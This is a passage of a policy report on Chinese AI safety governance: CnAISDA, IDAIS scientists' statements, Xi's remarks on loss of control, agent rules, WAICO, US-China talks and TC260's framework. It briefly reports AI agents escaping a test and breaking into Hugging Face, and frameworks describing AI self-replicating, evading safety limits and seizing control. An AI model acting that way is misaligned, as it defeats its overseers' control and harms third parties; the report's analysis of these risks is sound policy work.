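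The competition continued after the launch. Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai group stayed outside CnAISDA, although Zeng belongs to CnAISDA through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Later in 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, launched another body, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net (2025)).

### Eight members, two names and no budget

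The table matches CnAISDA's eight members with their people who signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

| Member | Signatories of an IDAIS statement |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Tang Jie |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Yao, He Tianxing, Xu Wei |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao, Fu Jie |
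| Peking University | Yang Yaodong |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Wei Kai and Hu Naying, in July 2025 only |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | None |

Six of the eight members already had a signatory when the association launched. The other two, CAICT and CCID, are the only members that belong to MIIT. The overlap is only weak evidence that CnAISDA is the scientists' existing circle with a ministry's institutes added, because China has only a handful of institutions that work seriously on frontier AI safety, and anyone who gathered them would have ended up with many of the same people.

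Unlike the others, CCID had little to do with AI safety. Much of its work is research and support services for government and industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination for CnAISDA, or that someone wanted a voice for industrial development to balance the safety researchers.

The association's name shows the same balancing. In Chinese it is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. In English, "safety" comes first and the "network" becomes an "association". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have reversed the order to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. They also suggest "association" avoids confusion with the international network of AISIs. The founders do not use the English name consistently. Tsinghua's report of the launch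 puts development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph, and Fu calls the body a network.

At the Paris summit, Fu explained the choice of a network by saying that many Chinese government departments, institutions and companies work on AI safety, and that a network lets all of them take part and share information where a single institute would not (Tsinghua CISS, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, 2025). Singer and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the government did not want to choose a winner among rival institutions. The two explanations are compatible. A network also costs the government very little, and the government can ignore it more easily than an agency of its own.

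In February 2025 DigiChina found that the association's website named ten experts but no director. The site was only in English, many of its links did not work, and its contact address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. In June, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Four months later, Elmgren and colleagues reported that little had changed.

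CnAISDA had no mandate to test models, and developers did not have to submit models to it. Three of its members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, had already evaluated AI systems as separate institutions, in some cases for dangerous abilities such as advising users on how to make hazardous chemicals.

Its legal status was vague as well. Fu said it had government support but did not name a department. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it "semi-governmental", which is probably the most precise description possible.

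### The launch document and the Venice statement

CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative in Paris, in English and Chinese. Most of it concerns international cooperation, such as sharing best practices among AISIs, agreeing on standards and helping developing countries govern AI. The third point comes closest to the scientists' statements. The table compares its wording with the Venice recommendations, which Gardels reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, and with a phrase from the Beijing statement that appears in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

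| Subject | IDAIS | CnAISDA in English | CnAISDA in Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" | further establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines |
| Early warning | "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" | give early warning of such AI systems |
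| Worst outcomes | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" (Beijing) | "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" | catastrophic or existential risks to humankind |

The Chinese text includes the Venice word "further", which the English text omits, but leaves out the Venice "thresholds", which the English text includes. Thresholds have to be defined and models measured against them, which is much more demanding than a general duty to give early warning. Foreign readers of the English version would therefore see a firmer proposal than Chinese officials reading the Chinese one. The difference may be deliberate, or the translator may simply have known the foreign vocabulary, so the English text is not good evidence of what the association proposed at home.

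The opening paragraphs provide even better evidence of borrowing. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese summary of the Venice statement published that September, includes a sentence that reads, in translation, that the international community's first positive steps show that cooperation on AI safety and governance is achievable even in a tense geopolitical situation. The Chinese launch document has a sentence with the same structure and much of the same vocabulary, including 积极举措表明,即使 ("positive steps show that, even"), but there the steps show that countries still have a strong will to cooperate. Two writers would be unlikely to arrive at the same phrasing independently, so whoever drafted the launch document almost certainly had the Venice text to hand. This is not surprising, since Yao and Xue signed in Venice and their institutes organised the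 launch.

The launch document uses the scientists' vocabulary but omits most of their demands. The Venice signatories had wanted a safety case for any model above an early-warning threshold, but the document attaches no requirement to exceeding one. It names no red lines, although the scientists had agreed on five in Beijing eleven months earlier, and it does not call for registration or outside audits. CnAISDA encourages countries to "increase investment" instead of asking for a third of research budgets.

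CnAISDA proposes in its first point that the international community should keep abreast of the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version refers to being able to contain the distribution (分发) of such models. This goes further than the diplomatic language suggests, because a government that followed the proposal would have to act before open-weight models were released.

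That is an awkward proposal for China, and Fu defended its companies' open models in the same week. In an article for the *South China Morning Post* about the association, she accepted that open-source systems might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, who had signed two statements with her but evidently disagreed with her on this. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* calls their exchange at the summit "testy".

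### The 2025 plenary and after

CnAISDA did little in public between February and July 2025. On 26 July, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended, it organised a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at WAIC in the same city. Concordia, whose staff attended the conference, calls this the first flagship session at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. The three main forums in 2024 covered global governance, industrial development and science.

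Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor of Shanghai, opened the session. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He was the first official to confirm this publicly. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the commission might be the association's sponsor, and Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but does not prove it. He also praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability, as shown by a 45-degree line on a graph.

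Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue also took part, but the most important speaker may have been Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT. He warned that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Yao had given more alarming warnings for years, but Yu has staff who can develop tests for such risks. CAICT also released an updated version of its safety pledge for Chinese companies at the session.

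Elmgren and colleagues add that panels hosted by CnAISDA that summer covered technical verification and the systemic risks of AI agents, topics that many in the audience had probably never heard discussed. The panels mattered, if modestly, because WAIC is also a trade fair, attended by people who build and sell AI.

Contacts with foreign AISIs, the association's stated purpose, have been harder to establish. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes American partners cautious. The American AISI was renamed that year, and its future became uncertain. Britain's AISI had previously approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.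 Both contacts took place before CnAISDA had any visible role.

On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, the association held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. It does not identify any of them as AISI staff.

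Yao opened the meeting by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei of Tsinghua, who signed the Shanghai statement, also spoke on benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The meeting's theme of critical infrastructure matches the London statement of three months earlier, but the concern is so general that this is weak evidence that the scientists set the agenda.

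CnAISDA has slightly changed how it describes its work. At the launch, its founders spoke of dialogue and collaboration with AISIs. In July 2026 it also promised to "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and to promote safety standards. The research presented that evening came from its members' teams, and there is still no sign that the association has commissioned an evaluation or written a standard.

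By then China had a more prominent organisation for its AI diplomacy. Governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, two days before CnAISDA's evening meeting. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to the Global South, and Fortune (2026) quotes a consultant who sees it as China's answer to an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. WAICO now clearly outranks CnAISDA and gets more publicity. At least on paper, it has not taken over CnAISDA's function, because WAICO is an organisation of governments with a broad interest in development, while CnAISDA still claims to represent China to AI safety institutes. Direct talks may be a more serious threat to that function, since China and the United States agreed in 2026 to hold a government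 dialogue on AI, and governments that talk directly have less need for professors as intermediaries.

### Representation abroad, standing at home

Critics can make a strong case that CnAISDA exists mainly for foreign audiences. It launched in Paris with an English-only website, and it imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it more to take part in global discussions than out of deep concern about safety, and they call it a "passport" to those discussions. Elmgren and colleagues compare it with the oversight system the Third Plenum had promised and find it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Much of this criticism comes from two papers by the same three people, so it does not amount to several independent judgements, but the facts about staff and budget support it.

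The best reply comes from the same authors, who expect the association to matter more for the standing it gives its members than for what it does itself. Since February 2025, a Chinese expert warning about catastrophic AI risk has been able to speak not just as a professor but on behalf of a body that claims to represent China, with a planning official on the platform confirming the government's support. On this view, the safety advocates gave the government the representation it wanted abroad in exchange for a better position at home.

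It is hard to measure how much that position improved. Before the association existed, Xue already advised the State Council and Yao had received his letter from Xi. Yu Xiaohui could have spoken about biological weapons without CnAISDA, although it gave him a prominent occasion to do so. Singer and colleagues point to the Politburo's warning of "unprecedented risks" in April 2025 as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. But the warning came only two months after the association's launch, at a session where the expert was Zheng, who is not among its known leaders.

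The CAICT pledge is a somewhat better example. CAICT, an institute with close ties to a ministry, chose the association's plenary to update the pledge, which companies had signed, and added a promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety. But it had written the first version in 2024, before the association launched, and would presumably have published the second elsewhere if the association had not existed.

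Elmgren and colleagues suggest that if China's leadership gave CnAISDA domestic work, such as evaluating frontier models, this would be strong evidence that it is concerned about the risks the scientists describe. In July 2026 the association still called itself a platform for dialogue and cooperation with foreign institutes.

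## What China's leaders have said and what has become binding

CnAISDA can host discussions of AI risk, but only China's leaders can order ministries to write rules about it. Between October 2023 and July 2026, those leaders moved from general appeals for human control of AI to calling loss of control a danger that governments must prevent. The rules changed less, and those that took effect in 2026 mostly concern AI products in use. None of them requires a company to test a frontier model for the abilities that the scientists' red lines prohibit.

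### Speeches and declarations, 2023 to 2025

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative could not have been a response to the Oxford statement, though both date from October 2023. MIRI dates the Foreign Ministry's text to 20 October, the last day of the Oxford meeting, and the scientists released their statement eleven days later.

Xi addressed the Initiative to all governments, and it created no duties for anyone in China. It recommends risk assessment, legislation and ethical guidelines, and calls for using AI to prevent AI risks. Its boldest proposal is an international institution to govern AI, which governments would discuss through the United Nations. The Chinese government wanted this institution to deal with "development, security, and governance" together, so safety could easily come last, whereas the international body that the Venice signatories later proposed would deal only with safeguards.

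China, the United States, Britain and more than twenty other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, a day after the Oxford statement appeared. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because developers failed to align them with human intentions. This is much closer to the scientists' concerns than the Initiative is. But the British government hosted the summit and led the drafting, so the wording is better evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it would have written. The signatories promised to cooperate and to meet again, but the declaration placed no binding rules on Chinese developers.

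The Third Plenum's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight carries much more weight inside China, but it does not mention loss of control or any other specific danger.

Xi accepted a more specific limit in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The scientists' five red lines include a ban on AI systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction, but do not address who decides to fire them. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people choose to ignore. As a remedy, he proposed rules agreed through the United Nations.

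At the Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was not an IDAIS signatory, but the Venice signatories had made a similar request seven months earlier, early enough to have had some influence. But Ambassador Zhang Jun had already called for "risk warning and response mechanisms" in his July 2023 speech, and early warning was already in the 2017 national plan.

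The State Council then repeated the phrase in its 2025 guidelines on "AI Plus", which made the systems for monitoring and emergencies part of a plan whose main aim is to get more companies across the economy to use AI. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a front-page article in the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, cites the guidelines as proof that China combines development with safety.

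At WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" and proposed the new international organisation that became WAICO. On the same day the Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which lists safety and controllability among its core principles and calls for a widely recognised safety governance framework. The IDAIS meeting on deception had ended in the same city the day before. The plan would have been drafted before then, so any overlap with the Shanghai statement must come from earlier contacts or from ideas that were already common.

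### Xi on loss of control

Xi himself spoke at the conference's opening ceremony on 17 July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that "we must" continue refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control".

Most of this had been said before. In English translation, the words about human control are identical to a sentence in the 2021 ethical norms from the committee that Xue Lan chaired, and the list of systems comes from the 2025 study session. The mention of loss of control matters more. The older word "controllable" could be read as a wish for domestic chips, but "loss of control" is hard to read that way.

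The idea had by then been present at lower levels of the Chinese system for almost two years. The first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 under CAC guidance, included a loss-of-control scenario. This order of events suggests that the idea reached the leader from technical committees and their expert advisers, but it does not show which experts introduced it.

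Much of the speech was about who would benefit from AI. Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also objected to stretching national security to cover AI, a reference to American export controls. China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The *People's Daily* article, at least in the *Global Times* version, quotes Xi's hope that AI will gallop "with both speed and stability" but omits his sentence on loss of control.

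Diplomats did adopt that sentence. On 15 September 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about warnings from American AI researchers, one of whom had just left Anthropic and said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson, answered that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Guo was plainly paraphrasing Xi's July speech, so within two months the sentence had become a standard official answer.

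Two other officials were more specific. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Reuters reported both statements in an article published by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026).

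Wang's description closely matches an event that July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. An official who had read the news could have worried about this without any statement from scientists. Chen's concern overlaps with the London statement, but a security minister has his own reasons to worry about foreign models that might be used against China.

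### The rules since January 2026

The table covers the main legal measures on AI safety since the start of 2026, including two that are still unfinished.

| Measure | Whom it binds | From when | Does it cover frontier model development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law | The state | 1 January 2026 | Only through general tasks for the authorities, such as supporting research and monitoring risks |
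| Guidelines on AI agents | Nobody strictly; they set out what the authorities expect of developers | May 2026 | No; they concern agents as products |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | Companies that offer such services | 15 July 2026 | No |
| Mandatory standard on the safety of agent applications | Nobody yet | No date; drafting began in July 2026 | Probably not, judging by its title and its focus on services to the public |
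| AI Law | Nobody yet | No date | Undecided |

The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest among these. Zhang Linghan (2026), who directs an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explains in the *Legal Daily* article *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that an amendment gave the law its first provision on AI. Under this provision, the state supports basic research and key technologies, improves ethical norms, strengthens the monitoring and assessment of risks, and finds new ways to supervise safety. Developers cannot violate the provision, because it assigns all these tasks to the state.

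Zhang wants the authorities to build on it by spelling out the safety duties of research institutions and of organisations that use AI, and by creating mechanisms for early warning, emergencies and tracing responsibility. These recommendations suggest that the law does not yet provide for them. The amendment also introduced heavier penalties for companies whose security failures have especially serious consequences. These penalties are binding, but they cover network security failures, which would not normally include a model deceiving its testers.

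The agent guidelines come closer to the scientists' subject. AI agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and MIIT issued the guidelines in May 2026 and listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

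This is narrower than what the scientists mean by loss of control. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the operational sense, but its user can still switch it off. All four abilities described in the guidelines assume that someone can do this. The guidelines do overlap with the Oxford request for a way to terminate dangerous systems, because a developer that can reliably block its own agents has part of the means to do so. However, it still could not shut down copies of its open-weight models that other people run.

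It is also doubtful how far the guidelines bind anyone. Their official title is *Implementation Guidelines on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*, and Chinese ministries normally use documents of this kind to steer officials and companies before writing enforceable rules. *The Standard*, however, describes them as rules that impose requirements on developers.

The enforceable rule may follow as a standard. In July 2026 China's standards administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard, *智能体应用安全基本要求*, or "basic safety requirements for agent applications". *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly trade digest, reports that CAC is in charge and that China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, leads the drafting. The digest takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the news it collects, but *The Standard* also reports that drafting has begun. Brian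 Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the agent standard would be the first mandatory one of its kind in the world.

This is the most promising way a safety requirement could become binding. Requiring that operators can always stop an agent would at least partly meet one of the scientists' oldest requests. There are reasons not to expect much more. The standard covers applications, and the digest describes it as filling a gap in services to the public, so a laboratory that used a powerful agent only for its own research would probably fall outside it. TC260 has also cut long-term risks from a draft standard before.

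The AI Law is so far only a promise. On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that the commission would speed up the legislative process. He had just praised the release of open-source Chinese models with trillions of parameters and their ten billion downloads worldwide. He said the law should balance development with safety and the present with the long term. China's economic planners evidently have a say in this law, and they also want the industry to grow. It is not yet clear whether the law will contain a threshold for frontier models, as the Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted.

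China's regulators can move quickly when they want to. According to an earlier issue of the weekly digest, CAC and four other bodies published interim measures on AI services that imitate human personalities on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Companies had about three months to adapt. In 2023, according to *The Standard*, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The Chinese government can therefore delay a powerful product without an AI law, but only if the company wants to offer it to the public.

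This regulatory system has no equivalent to some of the scientists' main requests. Chinese developers do not have to register training runs above a certain size, and the government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. The government relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, which covers less than the audits the Oxford signatories wanted. TC260 has started work on voluntary guidance about emergency management for AI applications, a small step towards the contingency plans the Venice signatories asked for.

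### An organisation that imposes no limits

Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026) lists representatives of Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes international cooperation and helps AI develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

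So far, there are few concrete plans behind the word "safe" in that sentence. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists three areas of work for WAICO. It will give priority to building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technology exchanges. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. It will also support the United Nations' role in governing AI. Xinhua adds that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development.

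That assurance probably helped to attract members. But the scientists wanted an international body that would hold states to minimum precautions and coordinate verification, and an organisation that promises not to constrain its members could hardly be that body. WAICO could still be useful to them one day as a place where many governments meet regularly to discuss AI, but the scientists would first have to persuade its members to change its role.

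WAICO's other obstacle is its membership. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 38. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion piece from Singapore, notes that the original 29 included no member of the G7 or the European Union. So WAICO lacks the United States, whose companies build most of the frontier models outside China, as well as Britain and the other rich countries that set up the first AI safety institutes.

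By late November 2026, most of WAICO's progress had been in legal steps. China's legislature approved the agreement, and on 9 November Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so (Yicai, 2026). He said China would now work to get the organisation running and concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South. The Russian government also accepted the agreement in November. Klerk (2026), a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement comes into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

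Chinese scholars outside the IDAIS circle have also noticed the shift in emphasis. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report for that year's WAIC, find that governments now put development first and that security issues have lost some of their prominence. They recommend that countries seek common ground on development and draw "clear red lines on security issues". They may have taken the expression "red lines" from the scientists, but it may equally have come from everyday Chinese politics, where officials have long drawn red lines around things like the minimum area of farmland.

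### Talks with the United States

Five months after the London signatories called on the United States and China to coordinate on AI, the two governments agreed to do so. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led this first round of talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026).

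After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not show that the two governments had agreed to discuss AI that surpasses human intelligence.

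The incident channel would help with the joint preparation for catastrophes that the scientists had asked for in Venice, but the agreement had more immediate causes. It came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and after weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. Both governments also had a trade truce to protect.

Only the American side has said much about the content of the talks. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. If the talks do cover testing before release, they will address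 one of the scientists' central requests, though sharing methods is much easier than letting the other side check the results. The published September texts mention neither testing nor verification.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry appears to have little to do with the dialogue. When Bloomberg asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, the spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department (Wallstreetcn 2026). He and Bessent are in charge of the dialogue, and their main business is tariffs and chips. This may keep the dialogue going, because neither side wants to upset the trade talks, but it also makes the dialogue easy to give up in exchange for other concessions.

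Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would go further than Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. Because the agreement was verbal and only one side has described it, it is weak evidence of any change in Chinese policy.

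On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". While the United States holds that position, the binding international red lines that the scientists want cannot be agreed, even if Beijing were willing to sign them. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

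## The AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control in July 2026. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had already made preventing it one of its principles for governing AI in September 2025, in the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 first published this guidance document in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Framework probably contains the most detailed official Chinese account of the dangers that the IDAIS scientists describe. It also covers made-up answers, job losses, chip supplies and political content.

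### Drafters, readers and legal weight

CAC guides the drafting, and TC260 releases each edition during China's annual National Cybersecurity Week. The organisations that do the work have changed. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, did it in 2025, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For the 2026 edition, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC centre for data and technology, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 organisations.

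The named organisers work on cybersecurity and internet policy, and no IDAIS signatory works at any of them. The signatories' colleagues may still have contributed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgments in the 2025 edition include leading research labs and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

According to Geopolitechs, CAC issues guidance because it became more cautious about binding law after its 2023 rules on generative AI, and the Framework's yearly editions allow it to keep its influence through TC260. The same commentary finds that much of China's academic debate on AI governance has had little effect on policy. That is one writer's impression from September 2025, and the Framework is a partial exception, since it has taken in, directly or indirectly, ideas that began with researchers.

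Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is written mainly for a domestic audience, which seems right. TC260 launched the 2025 edition at a Chinese event only a week before the United Nations General Assembly, and Chinese standards have followed from the framework. It also seems to have a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 publishes an official English translation and tied the 2024 edition to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that the day after the 2026 edition was released, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited it when asked about American researchers' warnings.

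The Framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, calls the 2026 edition a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products, in an interview for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 also turns parts of the Framework into standards quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, it drafted a map of the standards needed to carry out that edition. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks.

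On AI agents, the 2026 edition of the Framework collects work that was already under way. China had issued a national document on giving agents an identity, and the standards administration had approved the project for a mandatory agent standard two months before the edition appeared.

### The 2024 edition

Each version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework classifies the risks of AI, matches each risk with technical measures, and adds governance measures for the authorities, companies, industry bodies and users.

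TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. "Application" risks come from its use and range from leaks of office secrets to terrorism. A table at the end matches every risk with numbered paragraphs of countermeasures.

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of control last among the application risks, under ethics, after discrimination and the upheaval of the "traditional social order". It describes the risk in one sentence, which states that as AI develops, it might acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

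The 2024 framework's table lists only one technical measure against this danger, which is that government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have efficient emergency controls for the AI systems they use. Such controls would help if a system failed in a power station. They would do nothing about a model that escaped from the laboratory training it, which is the more worrying case if the danger is an AI that copies itself.

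The AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called on developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets, and on providers to limit features open to abuse and trace how customers use their systems. The London signatories made a similar request about training data nineteen months later, so on this point Chinese guidance came before the scientists' joint statements.

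The 2024 edition also contains a proposal similar to one of the scientists' oldest requests, a version of which the Beijing signatories had made six months earlier. TC260 wrote that China should register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and those in certain industries, and require them to have safety protection from design to maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not say who would keep the register, but the proposal went beyond the existing filing system for public services.

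The framework also calls for emergency plans, drills and a way to share information about threats. The Venice statement contains similar ideas, but it cannot be the source, because the scientists finished their meeting only the day before TC260 published the framework.

### The 2025 edition

Two developments that the drafters called "beyond expectation" prompted the revision. Developers had built models that reason much better, and had released small, capable models that anyone could download and run cheaply. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a *China Daily* article, quotes the new text at length.

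The revised AI Safety Governance Framework begins its passage on loss of control by saying that a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence beyond what people expect could not be ruled out, after which a system might acquire resources, replicate, become self-aware and seek power. Apart from the leap, the passage repeats the 2024 list almost item for item. If abilities can jump, a regulator that waits for warning signs may have no time to act between the first sign and the danger.

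TC260 also added a third class of risks, called "derivative", for AI's effects on society as a whole. It put the loss-of-control passage in this class, along with unemployment and the strain on electricity, land and water. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to the 2024 edition, but the 2024 text has only two, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes.

The framework also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its passage on weapons, where it refers to losing control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and over the ability to make them. Training data may include the basics, and some systems can also look up further material, so extremists or terrorists could learn enough to design and use such weapons. The danger here comes from people, so the passage is not a second warning about rogue AI.

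The discussion of open models was mostly new. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters recognized that flaws in a base model spread to every product developers build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this countermeasure unsatisfying, and it does not address criminals' use of open models.

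TC260 now offered remedies for loss of control itself. It added a principle called "trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control". In an appendix on trustworthy AI, it called for human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to cut a system off at once. These measures were the nearest the Framework had come to the Oxford request for a way to terminate a dangerous system but, like the later agent guidelines, they would not stop copies that other people run.

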